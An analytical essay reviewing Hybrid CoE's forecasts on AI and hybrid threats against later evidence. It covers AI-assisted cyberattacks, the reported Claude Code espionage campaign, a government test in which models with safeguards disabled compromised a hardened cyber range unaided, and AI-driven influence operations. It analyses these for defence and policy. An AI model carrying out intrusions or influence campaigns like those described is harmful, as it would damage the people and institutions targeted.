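# Hybrid CoE's trend reports and horizon scanning on emerging and disruptive technologies

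## What does Hybrid CoE forecast about technology, and how does it reach its forecasts?

The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) is an international expert organization in Helsinki. It trains officials, runs exercises and publishes studies of how hostile states and their proxies put pressure on democracies by means short of open war. Some of these studies look at future technology, and they share the forecast that artificial intelligence, drones, new networks and similar technologies will make such pressure cheaper, better aimed and harder to trace. Hybrid CoE reaches this view mostly by bringing experts together and writing up their discussions. Its two main technology forecasts, a 2021 report on cyberspace and a wider survey from 2019–2020, give no numerical probabilities or dates.

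### The Centre and its subject

In April 2016 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief invited member states to consider founding a centre for countering hybrid threats, and that December the EU and NATO councils backed the idea. According to Hybrid CoE's *Establishment*, nine countries, including the United States, signed the founding memorandum on 11 April 2017. The Centre is autonomous and works with both the EU and NATO. Under the memorandum, which Hybrid CoE (2025) quotes in its work plan for that year, its job is to be a "hub of expertise" that helps participating states build their civil and military capacity against hybrid threats, with a special focus on European security. It had only 44 staff at the start of 2025.

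Hybrid CoE included every EU and NATO member after Albania joined as its 36th participating state, but the United States withdrew in February 2026, leaving 35. A presidential memorandum of 7 January had ordered the US withdrawal from a number of international organizations, and Hybrid CoE confirmed that it had received notice. ITIF's *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026) summarizes the US administration's argument that such bodies are duplicative, inefficient and out of line with US priorities. The Centre's director, Teija Tiilikainen, called the decision regrettable and said that the work would continue with the remaining members. The Centre may also lose funding, since its 2025 work plan counted on a US State Department grant for part of its work on the Western Balkans.

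Hybrid CoE describes hybrid threats as coordinated, synchronized actions that deliberately target the systemic weaknesses of democratic states and institutions and exploit the thresholds of detection and attribution (establishing who carried out an attack). The concept is older than the Centre, but according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), it stayed largely within academic and strategic debate in Europe until 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea using unmarked soldiers and other unconventional tactics.

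Together with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the Centre developed a model of 13 domains in which hybrid threats can appear: administration, culture, cyber, diplomacy, economy, information, infrastructure, intelligence, legal, military, political, social and space. Under this model, a cyberattack is part of a hybrid threat only if the same actor also uses other tools, against weaknesses in other domains, towards the same goal. AI and quantum technology are means that an actor can use across several domains, not domains themselves. This makes the Centre's forecasting harder than ordinary technology forecasting, because it has to predict what AI will be able to do and also judge who will want to use it and what they will combine it with.

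### Where technology appears in the publications

The Centre publishes several series, which differ in authority. The numbered Trend Reports are its forward-looking series. For each theme, the Centre convenes an expert pool of academics and practitioners and bases the report on their meetings. Each Trend Report has a disclaimer that the authors are responsible for the views expressed, so its forecasts are not the agreed position of 35 governments. Working Papers are more tentative. Thiele's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Working Paper 6, opens with a notice describing the series as "work in progress" without peer review. The Papers series, which includes Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), presents finished analyses built around research questions.

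Technology is a minor subject in Hybrid CoE's main series, the Trend Reports. Six of the first ten deal with a country or region: Russia, the Western Balkans, China (twice), the Middle East and North Africa, and the EU's eastern neighbours. No. 3 is about law, and No. 10, *Threat potential in the economy*, is about the economy, with China again at its centre. One of the four trends in No. 4, on the information environment, is new technology. Only No. 6, on cyberspace, is mainly about technology.

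Two more Trend Reports have appeared since. Hybrid CoE lists No. 11 as a report on political trends in the Middle East and North Africa, and No. 12 is Turnbull's *Western Balkans*, published in September 2026. Only one of the twelve Trend Reports is about technology, and it is more than five years old.

### The making of Trend Report 6

The Centre's Cyber Expert Pool first met in Helsinki on 12–13 February 2020. Hybrid CoE published *The future of cyberspace and hybrid threats* in April 2021. Its main author, Catharina Candolin of the Defence Command Finland, compiled it with Centre staff from the meeting's outcomes and pool members' comments.

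Four of the report's twelve contributors are Centre staff. The other eight are Candolin, academics from Carleton, Leiden, Bielefeld and Maastricht universities, a fellow of the French Institute of International Relations, a researcher from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn and a scientist from VTT, Finland's technical research centre. The group is reasonable for a discussion of cyber policy, but none of the twelve worked for a company that develops AI. That seems a real gap in a report that puts AI first among its trends and ends by calling for more dialogue between policymakers and technology companies.

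Candolin and her colleagues describe three trends: more disruptive use of AI, a larger role for cyber operations in times of crisis, and growing dependence between policy and technology. Each chapter explains one trend, gives cases and ends with a list of "issues to monitor", thirteen in all. Most of these are open questions. For example, the authors ask when the first AI-supported cyberattack will take place, but do not offer an answer. When they do make a prediction, they use words such as "likely", "highly probable" and "in the near future".

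The fourteen months matter because the Covid-19 pandemic took hold during them. The experts met before it had reached most of Europe, yet the chapter on crises consists almost entirely of pandemic cases. These include the attack on Brno University Hospital in March 2020 and the theft and doctored leak of European Medicines Agency correspondence that December. The writers must have added these cases after the meeting. This makes the chapter closer to a description of the previous year than to a forecast, though it doesn't make it wrong.

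It is also hard to tell how much of the rest the experts agreed on. The footnotes credit the pool's discussion for only a few passages, which cover near-term AI cyber threats, failures that spread from one system to another, and drones. Several passages on influence operations are based instead on the Centre's earlier Trend Report 4. According to the foreword, the purpose of an expert pool is "not to pursue a single truth" but to offer several perspectives. The published text, though, records no disagreement among the members about the future of AI.

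### HYFUTEC

The Centre's wider technology forecast came from a separate project, HYFUTEC ("Hybrid Warfare: Future and Technologies"), which began almost a year before the cyber pool met. It was a horizon-scanning exercise, a systematic search for developments that may matter later. The Centre's strategy and defence network launched the project in March 2019 and ran it jointly with a private firm, StratByrd Consulting. The project held events in Helsinki, Berlin, Vienna and Stockholm and supplied an online course to the Baltic Defence College in Tartu. In September 2020 the organizers presented selected findings at Hybrid CoE's *'Mind the Gaps' online symposium* to an audience from 26 participating states, the EU, NATO and the private sector.

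Thiele and Schmid (2020), in *Hybrid Warfare*, a two-page summary of the findings, name 19 technologies as particularly relevant. The project examined seven of them in more depth:

- 5G
- artificial intelligence
- autonomous systems
- cyber and electronic warfare
- extended reality (virtual and augmented reality)
- quantum sciences
- space

The other twelve are additive manufacturing (3D printing), biotechnology, cloud computing, communication networks, directed energy (laser and microwave weapons, for instance), distributed ledgers such as blockchains, hypersonics, the internet of things, microelectronics, nano-materials, nuclear modernization and ubiquitous sensors.

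The list is very broad, running from consumer electronics to nuclear weapons. Some entries overlap (5G is a communication network), and the summary gives no criteria for inclusion. The list omits social media, though it was one of the topics the September symposium examined more closely. Because the list is so broad, it is weak evidence of foresight that a listed technology later turned out to matter. The choice of seven is more informative, because the project had to leave things out.

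HYFUTEC's central claim is that new technology acts as a catalyst for hybrid action. Thiele and Schmid mean that it improves an attacker's starting position and adds to the available tools, which extends the reach of hybrid operations and raises their chances of success. They point out that much of this technology is inexpensive and commercially available, and that attackers can now achieve even strategic objectives without being physically present. They also expect the same technologies to help defenders recognize and counter attacks. This is all plausible, but it is hard to see what would refute it, since a rise in either successful attacks or successful defence would fit. Thiele and Schmid would need to specify which side gains more, and from which technology.

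Thiele and Schmid do take a side on one point. They argue that Russia and China, by combining new technologies with new operational concepts, have become technological as well as military rivals of the West and "are beginning to gain an edge". This claim could be tested in principle, but they propose no measure of the edge and treat two very different countries as one case. Hybrid CoE's later work on AI separates the two and describes cooperation with China as a possible enabler of Russia's future AI capabilities, which suggests that Russia is not already ahead in AI.

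The catalyst claim has less independent support than the number of publications suggests. Ralph Thiele wrote Working Paper 6 on AI, co-wrote the HYFUTEC summary and edited the later book of the same name, so the agreement between these texts largely reflects one author's views. He is the chief executive of StratByrd Consulting, according to the publisher's description of his *Hybrid Warfare*.

Daniel Fiott was much more cautious in *Digitalization and hybrid threats* (the Centre's Paper 13, 2022), which discusses what NATO and the EU call emerging and disruptive technologies, from AI to quantum computing. He accepts that they may be part of the next revolution in military affairs, but says it is "not clear" how they will shape future conflict or the strategies against hybrid threats. He treats them as part of the longer process of digitalization. Fiott does not contradict HYFUTEC, since one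 can believe that technology will favour hybrid action without knowing what form this will take. But the difference in confidence is large, and the more cautious text is the one that appeared in the series for finished analyses. Fiott's position also looks better supported, judging by the evidence Thiele and Schmid set out in their summary.

### What the method can show

A two-day meeting of a dozen or so specialists is a decent way to find out what informed people think is worth watching. It can bring together knowledge that no single person has, and a lawyer or a political scientist may well see a use for a technology that an engineer would miss. It is a much weaker way to find out how likely something is, because people in one room influence each other and nobody counted how many of them held each view. There is also a selection effect, since an organization that exists to counter hybrid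 threats asks experts on hybrid threats to identify trends in them, and they are likely to find many. The Centre says that its Trend Reports should separate real threats from things that merely look like threats, but Trend Report 6 does not place any technology in the second group.

The missing dates are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check the forecasts. Scoring a forecast takes a clearly described event, a deadline and preferably a probability. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens by the deadline and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a low average over many forecasts is good. Trend Report 6 calls it "highly probable" that state and non-state actors will have cheap access in the future to the technology for tailoring political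 messages to individuals. Without a deadline, this forecast can never be counted as wrong, and it would be as true if the event happened in 2035 as in 2022. "Highly probable" might also mean 70% to one reader and 95% to another. Readers can still check which developments had happened by a given date and what the report overlooked, though that falls well short of a score.

In the Centre's defence, it is hard to make dated predictions about hybrid threats. They depend on the choices of adversaries who try to avoid notice, so even a precise forecast might be impossible to settle if nobody can establish who did what. The reports are also meant as background for policymakers, who may find a good list of questions more useful than a doubtful percentage. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Centre does sometimes use dates. Turnbull gives Trend Report 12 a horizon of three to five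 years, and she expects Montenegro and Albania to join the EU within two to four, which anyone can check in the autumn of 2030.

The Centre has also revisited some of its earlier forecasts. Trend Report 8 reviewed the China trends from Trend Report 5 after eighteen months and found them still valid, but stronger, broader and in a different order, with regime survival now first. The Centre was assessing its own work, and "still valid" is a lenient standard, but it did publicly review a named set of claims. It has also published second reports on the Middle East and the Western Balkans, the latter after six years.

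No Trend Report has done the same for technology. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial intelligence in hybrid threat operations* (October 2026) returned to AI, but it is a Strategic Analysis, part of a series of short papers on timely questions, and two new authors wrote it. The Centre may review past forecasts without publishing the results. It has run an internal system for monitoring open sources since spring 2020, and in 2024 it added monthly reports and an annual Hybrid Threat Trend Outlook. The outlook would be a natural place to compare old expectations with events.

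A Dutch series is an example of a more regular public exercise. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, and the research organization TNO scanned the same field for 2020 and beyond. HCSS's *A Horizon Scan of Trends and Developments in Hybrid Conflicts* explains that they drew on literature, media, expert sessions and exchanges with similar institutes. HCSS's *Horizon scan Hybrid Trends and Developments* (2021) gives December 2019 as the cut-off date for its information, calls the work a "first iteration" and advises repeating it periodically. A later scan, HCSS's *New Technologies Changing Strategies* (2024), is a literature review that looks five years ahead and sorts the field into five trends, including the weaponization of digitalization and the distortion of reality. For each trend, it covers the vulnerabilities that create an opening, the actors' motives, and what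 they do now and might do later. Neither the Dutch scans nor HYFUTEC is a set of scored predictions, but readers can compare the two Dutch scans to see what changed.

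## How did the Centre expect AI to change cyberattacks, and what has happened?

The Centre expected AI to make cyberattacks cheaper, faster, more common and harder to trace. Much of this has happened. British officials describe AI-assisted attacks as faster and cheaper, and report a clear rise in them in the autumn of 2026. The evidence on tracing attackers is mixed, and there is little sign so far of the spreading infrastructure failures that worried the experts most.

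### Thiele's working paper

Thiele set out an early version of the argument in Working Paper 6, the March 2020 paper on AI from the HYFUTEC project. He treats AI as a group of methods that improve many tasks armed forces and intelligence services already perform. Most of his examples help the defender. Software can search drone footage and point an analyst to suspicious objects, and the US Air Force uses AI to predict which aircraft need repair. Facial recognition makes it harder for a state to hide soldiers or proxies, which is a problem for an attacker who depends on staying unidentified. But Thiele expects hybrid aggressors to benefit too, for instance from faster data analysis and better unmanned systems.

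Thiele is more worried in the second half of the paper. AI-capable weapons are fairly cheap and easy to obtain, so he expects proxies and other non-state groups to get them. He thinks some states may supply them deliberately, as they have with conventional arms. He also argues that advanced societies are becoming "perilously dependent" on networks of data. Attackers may therefore shift from manipulating messages to manipulating the databases and algorithms that a society runs on, an idea he credits to Rick Meessen of TNO. AI is itself a weak point, since an adversary can corrupt its training data and it may fail in situations unlike those it was trained on.

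Thiele therefore warns that AI must not gain too much authority over decisions at the political-strategic level. He calls trained algorithms black boxes because people can't see how they arrive at a result. The result may be excellent, mistaken or deliberately manipulated, and an outsider will find it hard to judge which, especially in a new situation. He recommends that people keep the final decision and that governments certify AI systems and invest in oversight, which he thinks gets too little money compared with performance.

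This seems right, but it fits poorly with other parts of the paper. Thiele also wants AI to simulate ongoing crises in real time for political leaders, and he values it for speeding up decisions. A leader who gets a recommendation in minutes may have no time to check it, so the system could in practice gain authority that no one granted it. Thiele quotes researcher Margarita Konaev's warning that fast-moving autonomous systems may push people out of life-and-death decisions, but he doesn't say how much authority would be too much.

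On cyberattacks the paper is thin. Thiele names cyber operations among the things AI will improve, but he doesn't explain how.

### The argument of Trend Report 6

The explanation came a year later, in Hybrid CoE's Trend Report 6. Candolin and her colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. AI takes over tasks in a cyberattack that people currently perform.
2. Attacks therefore become cheaper and faster.
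3. More actors can mount them, against more targets.
4. The attacks are also precisely aimed and difficult to attribute.

The first three steps fit together well. The claim about attribution needs a separate argument, because replacing a human hacker with software doesn't obviously hide who sent it. The report gives two partial reasons elsewhere. An attacker is harder to identify when the damage comes at the end of a long chain of causes, and having more active groups makes it harder to tell states from criminals.

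They also expected AI to do things too complex for people, such as exploiting weaknesses in the defenders' own AI systems. The near-term threats they list include automated hacking, synthetic speech for impersonation and finely targeted spam. They took the list partly from an article about an earlier warning from AI experts.

The authors were cautious about AI itself. They thought its use was largely restricted to routine tasks and processing large amounts of data, and that its progress was less striking than people imagined. They were right about the direction of change but probably underestimated the technology.

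### The first AI-supported attack

Trend Report 6 asked when the first AI-supported cyberattack would take place. The answer depends on whether "AI-supported" means that human hackers use AI as an assistant or that an AI agent (a system that performs multi-step tasks with little human direction) carries out most of the attack.

AI assistance came in gradually, so there is no obvious first case. An account in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, describes state-linked hackers using Google's Gemini model. Iranian hackers asked it for help with error messages and with researching their targets. North Korean hackers asked for help with code, and Chinese hackers asked for technical advice when they got stuck partway through an intrusion. In all these cases, people ran the operation and consulted the model roughly as they might a knowledgeable colleague.

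The best example of an attack run largely by AI is the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company reported that AI automated 80–90% of the intrusion work and that the campaign targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers breached only a small number of their targets, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

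The first reported case therefore came in November 2025, about four and a half years after Trend Report 6, though an earlier one may have gone unnoticed or unpublished. The 80–90% figure is a share of the work, and the remaining 10–20% could include the most important decisions, so the campaign wasn't necessarily close to running without people.

The campaign also wasn't clearly a hybrid threat, because cyber espionage alone doesn't count as one under the Centre's model. It provides an answer to the question Candolin and her colleagues asked about cyberattacks, but it is weaker evidence for their larger concern.

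### Cost, speed and numbers

The best support for the forecast of cheaper and faster attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen this rise since September. The NCSC said AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence while cutting their costs. It attributed this largely to freely available hacking software, built for security testing, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This closely matches what Trend Report 6 predicted.

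The agency added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. So these incidents did not involve the forecast use of AI for tasks too complex for people. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, NCSC similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

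More than five years passed between the forecast and a rise in attacks that officials could see. In June 2026 Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, still described the situation in Finland as stable in *Cybersecurity in the first half of 2026* (2026), though it listed the use of AI in attacks as a key concern. On 3 November Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts were seeing a surge in newly discovered software flaws but had not yet observed a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may be about different measures, or incident reports may have been delayed.

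Thiele's point that AI helps both sides also holds up. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in the same November speech that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Major technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But these repairs protect only organizations that install them, and Horne worried about weaknesses that people had tolerated for far too long. In *cyber space and technology*, the Centre still presents AI as an opportunity for both hybrid attackers and those who counter them.

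### More attackers, and who they are

The forecast that AI would let more actors mount attacks has some support from a case investigated by the Finnish security company WithSecure (2026). A group it calls GREYVIBE targeted Ukraine and European organizations with several custom malicious programs, and WithSecure thinks the group developed all of them with help from language models. The group repeatedly made mistakes in hiding its work, and the company rates its skill as low to moderate. A group like this might not have been able to build its own tools a few years earlier. But it also appears to have links to cybercriminals, so it might have bought them instead.

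The same case counts against the forecast about attribution. WithSecure attributed the activity with high confidence to Russian-speaking operators in the Moscow time zone whose aims fit Russian state interests. Anthropic attributed the Claude Code campaign to a Chinese group with equal confidence. AI did not hide the attackers in either case, and relying on a commercial model may even have exposed the Chinese group, since the company that runs the model discovered the misuse.

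Two cases are limited evidence, and the sample is biased because investigators publish the campaigns they trace. An attacker who used AI to hide successfully would be missing from the record. The defender's advantage may also be temporary. No company can notice when attackers run an open model on their own computers, and the NCSC names cheap open models as one cause of the recent rise. Identifying operators in Moscow also doesn't prove that the Russian government directed them. Hybrid attackers exploit this gap, which existed long before AI. The forecast that AI makes attribution harder could still come true, but the published cases don't yet support it.

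The autumn rise in incidents shouldn't all be treated as growth in hybrid threats, because it may include criminal attacks. The NCSC's account refers to incidents across multiple sectors, and Martin's report of it gives no split between states and criminals. Candolin and her colleagues argue that crime matters to the subject anyway, because a mass of criminal attacks makes state activity harder to spot and wears down trust in institutions. This is a fair point about the effects of crime, but those effects don't make a ransomware gang part of a hybrid campaign.

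Thiele's forecast about proxies has mostly not come true yet. Russia already uses disposable networks of people for sabotage in Europe. In *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, an October 2026 RUSI commentary, Ahana Datta Fasel argues that AI agents able to adapt on their own could make this approach cheaper and more persistent. She writes "could", which suggests that human recruits still carry out the sabotage.

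### Infrastructure and cascading effects

The most serious forecast in Trend Report 6 concerns cascading effects, in which a failure in one system spreads to others that depend on it. A power cut, for example, can interrupt communications and the supply of water and food. Trend Report 6 forecast that AI-supported attacks on infrastructure would increase and that some attackers would try to cause a cascade, which could be the goal itself or could create enough confusion to cover another operation.

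The paper's example is the 36-hour closure of Gatwick Airport near London in December 2018, after people reported drones nearby. The closure disrupted flights around the world at little or no cost to whoever was responsible. This is a good example of cheap disruption, but the paper doesn't suggest that AI played any part, and it names no perpetrator or political aim. It argues only that AI could multiply the destructive power of drones. The closure shows how fragile a busy airport is, which would be true without any progress in AI.

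According to the report, even the people who build and maintain the systems find it hard to identify everything that contributes to a cascade. If so, an outside attacker should also find it hard to plan one, which makes a carefully designed cascade less likely than the report implies. This difficulty matters less to an attacker who wants general confusion and doesn't care which systems fail.

Events since then support the concern about physical disruption more than the concern about AI. ISD's *Foreign Hybrid Threats in the EU* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least 145 incidents that Russia has conducted across Europe since 2022, including arson, sabotage and drone incursions, none of which require AI. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026) describes a three-day NATO exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where participants faced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure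 together with AI-generated disinformation. The exercise shows what planners fear, but it isn't evidence that the forecast came true.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which readers can check in November 2028. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) also has projections to 2028. The NCSC could easily be right about the attacks while there is still no example of the cascade forecast in Trend Report 6, because an attack on infrastructure need not cause a cascade.

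### Crises and technology companies

The other two trends in the report depend less on AI. Candolin and her colleagues argue that crises attract attacks, because society is busy with the emergency and less able to watch for other dangers. A cyberattack in March 2020 forced Brno University Hospital to reschedule operations and send new patients elsewhere. Its laboratories still worked, but they couldn't transfer results to the hospital's databases, and medics had to make notes by hand. That year, false claims that 5G had caused the coronavirus outbreak led people to harass telecom engineers and set fire to masts in several European countries.

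The report attributes neither the Brno attack nor the arson to a state, so neither is a confirmed hybrid threat. But both show that the same attack does more harm during a crisis. It is less certain that crises also make attacks more frequent. The World Health Organization reported a fivefold increase in attacks during the pandemic, and the Russian incidents since 2022 have accompanied a major war. But Russia is a party to that war rather than taking advantage of somebody else's emergency. The rise in the autumn of 2026 also fits this trend poorly, since the NCSC attributes it mainly to the supply of cheap tools.

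According to the chapter on crises, damage depends less on how ingenious the attacker is than on how resilient the target is, and much of the malware used during the pandemic was old. This argument has held up better than most of the AI forecasts, and the NCSC made nearly the same one about AI six years later.

The third trend is that governments and technology companies increasingly depend on each other. The main example is the dispute over whether the Chinese company Huawei should supply equipment for 5G networks. The equipment was expected to bring economic benefits, but governments feared that it could give another state a way into critical infrastructure. Some governments banned it completely, and others allowed it in less sensitive parts of their networks. Those that had already installed it faced a large bill for replacing it. The report raised the question of what might cause a similar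 debate about AI.

The Claude Code campaign is a good candidate. Governments in the Huawei dispute worried that a supplier might serve a hostile state, whereas in this case a hostile state's hackers misused a supplier's product, and the supplier detected, disrupted and publicly attributed the campaign. Intelligence services and specialist security firms used to do most attribution, but it can now also depend on what an AI company notices and decides to publish. This trend seems to have the strongest support of the three, although it was mostly a description of a dependence that already existed in 2021.

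### The 2026 "playbook" analysis and the latest tests

*Artificial intelligence in hybrid threat operations*, by Tinna Þuríður Sigurðardóttir of the Central Bank of Iceland and Martin Cvetko of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, was published by Hybrid CoE on 15 October 2026. They sort the uses of AI into three clusters of capabilities, based on what the attacker wants to achieve: shaping what a society believes, by generating and amplifying content; penetrating digital systems, by probing and exploiting them; and directing effort, by sensing and choosing targets. They conclude that AI adds tools to hybrid operations and "structurally alters existing threats".

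The subtitle, *How AI empowers the existing adversarial playbook*, sounds more modest than this conclusion. The two are compatible if hostile states keep doing the same kinds of things while AI changes the cost, the scale and how many actors can take part. Read this way, the thesis fits the NCSC's November findings very well, since old weaknesses and methods produced a new volume of attacks. However, "structurally" is vague, and almost any large change in cost could count as structural.

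Less than seven weeks later, on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published the results of a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no flaws in it, and the models carried out original security research during their attacks. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

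The conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Even so, the change from one generation of models to the next is large. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", and the agency titled its own response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A week earlier, it had stressed that the attacks it was seeing used nothing new. These positions are compatible because the earlier one describes what attackers were doing in the autumn, while the later one describes what the strongest models can do.

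Sigurðardóttir and Cvetko's thesis still holds, but the word "existing" is now less reassuring. The models were still breaking into a network, which is an old kind of attack, but a task that would normally need skilled specialists now seems to cost less than $200 in computing, at least without defenders present. If attackers get models this capable without safeguards, advice based on familiar weaknesses may no longer be enough, because the models can look for unfamiliar ones. The tests don't show whether AI could plan a whole hybrid campaign, with sabotage, propaganda and diplomatic pressure all serving one goal. That would depart much further from the existing playbook, and it would need a very different kind of test.

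## How did the Centre expect AI to change influence operations, and what has it found?

In 2020 and 2021 the Centre forecast that hostile states would use AI to send people political messages based on their personal data, and that realistic fake videos would soon be easy to make. Such videos have since appeared, but there is much less evidence of large-scale personal targeting. The Centre's research in 2026 found that AI had mainly made older propaganda methods cheaper and faster.

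### The forecasts

The first forecast is in Hybrid CoE's *Trends in the Contemporary Information Environment* (2020), better known as Trend Report 4. The Centre's information experts met in Helsinki in November 2019 and settled on four changes: people agree less about what is true, the media industry is changing, private platforms dominate it, and new technologies offer new tools for interference. The last covers deepfakes (video or audio that AI has created or altered to show something that never happened) and microtargeting (tailoring messages to small groups or single people).

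The experts were fairly calm about deepfakes. Most deepfakes were still mediocre, and the experts thought analysts would expose a fake video too quickly for it to change an election, "at least for now". They saw more danger in what they called an information ambush, where a lie only has to last long enough to excuse a particular action. In 2017, for example, a hacker put false statements on the Qatari news agency's account without using a deepfake, and Qatar's neighbours used the statements as a pretext for isolating the country. The experts also suggested that fake audio might come next, since it is easy to produce and harder to check than video.

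Microtargeting alarmed the experts much more. They introduced the term "hyper-personalized influence targeting" and gave four reasons to worry about it. It would be cheap enough for non-state groups, which could also rent it from consultancies. Better AI and psychological models would make the messages more effective. Attackers could work on an industrial scale. They would also mostly stay below the threshold of war, where Western governments were badly prepared to respond. The claim about effectiveness matters most but has the least support. The experts cited Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used personality profiles in the US presidential election and the Brexit campaign, but gave no measurement of whether the profiles changed anyone's vote.

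A year later, Candolin and her colleagues adopted the idea in Hybrid CoE's Trend Report 6 and gave AI a larger role. They described an attacker who uses AI to collect large amounts of data, searches it to learn about individuals, and sends them tailored messages, perhaps with manipulated pictures or video. Software makes it possible to repeat this for a very large audience. They thought this would blur the line between tactical psychological operations, which target particular people, and strategic communication with whole societies.

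The report's example of harvesting is Zhenhua Data, a private Chinese company that had been collecting names since 2017 for its Overseas Key Information Database, which held over 2.4 million. The company wanted details of countries' infrastructure, military deployments and public opinion, as well as analysis of people with military, political and business backgrounds. This is good evidence of data collection, but the report doesn't mention anyone using the database to send messages. A list of prominent people also looks more useful for spying or recruitment than for mass persuasion.

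The report's other example is from Ukraine, where Russian forces used electronic warfare equipment, commercial drones and fake mobile phone towers to intimidate people. The messages did arrive, but a fake tower reaches whichever phones are nearby. This is targeting by location, which requires no knowledge of anyone's personality, so this example doesn't show the whole process working either.

Candolin and her colleagues also predicted that highly realistic deepfakes would "probably" be accessible in the near future. This has come true. The EU's diplomatic service reports in its fourth study of foreign information manipulation (EEAS, 2026) that synthetic audio has become a standard technique and that attackers now clone real people's voices. AI-generated videos impersonating specific individuals are also becoming more credible. Yet two of the busiest Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload,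 still put out videos that an average viewer can easily recognize as fake, which suggests that many attackers don't think quality is worth the effort.

In *AI-based technologies in hybrid conflict* (the Centre's Paper 14), Nicolas Mazzucchi was more concerned with who would get the tools. He expected AI to make it easier for weaker military powers and non-state groups to run influence operations using fake people, fake videos and a false impression of consensus. He recommended that NATO, the EU and European countries update their doctrine for influence and counter-influence operations, build their own capacity to detect deepfakes, and train dedicated staff. He was right to single out false consensus, because creating it requires many fake voices but no data about the audience, and later campaigns have relied on it heavily.

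### Ambitions, capabilities and use

Heidi Hanhijärvi's Paper 29, which Hybrid CoE published in March 2026, is the closest check on these forecasts, although she didn't set out to test them. She examines how China and Russia have built AI into their strategies for manipulating information abroad, their national capabilities and their operations. She combined desk research with an expert workshop in September 2025, when she also stopped collecting data.

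Much of her evidence on operations comes from technology companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which can see little of what a Chinese group does with a Chinese model. She also excludes electronic warfare, so the paper doesn't show whether Russia developed the phone-based methods it used in Ukraine.

Under a 2017 plan, the Chinese government aims to make the country a major AI innovation centre by 2030. Since at least 2018, Chinese military researchers have wanted to use AI to manipulate social media abroad, though some worried that Western tools would bring Western biases. In recent years Chinese actors have moved from flooding platforms with favourable posts towards using algorithms to influence individual users, an approach known as "algorithmic cognitive warfare". China also has the means to do this. Hanhijärvi puts the best Chinese models three to six months behind American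 ones, although the country's semiconductor industry is at least five years behind.

The best-known Chinese operation, Spamouflage, is cruder than this. The network has run thousands of fake accounts since 2017 under the guidance of China's Ministry of Public Security. It has used AI-generated news anchors against Taiwanese officials and spread memes falsely accusing a Taiwanese presidential candidate of embezzlement. During the American elections of 2022 and 2024, its accounts posed as US voters, using AI-generated avatars and images. These tactics depend on impersonation and volume and don't require much knowledge of the reader.

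GoLaxy, a Chinese company with close ties to the security services and the military, comes much closer to the forecast. According to leaked documents, China has used GoLaxy's technology to monitor public sentiment and create operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. The company combines data mining with generative AI to follow specific users, write content for them and hold conversations that adapt as they reply, which is almost exactly what the experts described in Trend Report 4. The case shows that China is trying to do this but not that it works, because Hanhijärvi gives no figures for how many people the system contacted or persuaded, and the description she quotes of it as "a highly efficient propaganda engine" comes from an opinion article.

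Russia has similar ambitions but much weaker capabilities. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leading country in AI would rule the world, but Russia's national AI strategy is vague and leaves most of the work to businesses. Sanctions, a shortage of talent and dependence on foreign hardware hold the sector back. Russian operators therefore use whatever AI tools they can get on the open market, including Western models, and Hanhijärvi finds that they make little effort to hide it.

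One example is CopyCop, a Russian network that runs hundreds of fake news websites and has used generative AI to invent journalists for them. It also uses AI to translate, plagiarize and edit articles from real news sites. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive, is one of the people behind it. Mazzucchi's forecast about access looks sound here, since this work no longer needs a staff of writers and translators. The evidence about groups acting without state support is thinner, because Paper 29 covers only networks linked to China or Russia.

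This is hard to reconcile with HYFUTEC's picture of Russia gaining a technological edge over the West. Hanhijärvi credits Russia with long experience and a willingness to experiment, but Russia had both before it had generative AI.

### Few real readers

Hanhijärvi's main qualification is that, in both countries' operations, AI has mostly added to older tactics, and most AI-assisted campaigns reached few real users. The exceptions include a group of more than 30 pro-Chinese YouTube accounts, which drew over 120 million views before researchers exposed it in December 2023, and operators linked to China who placed AI-written articles in mainstream Latin American media.

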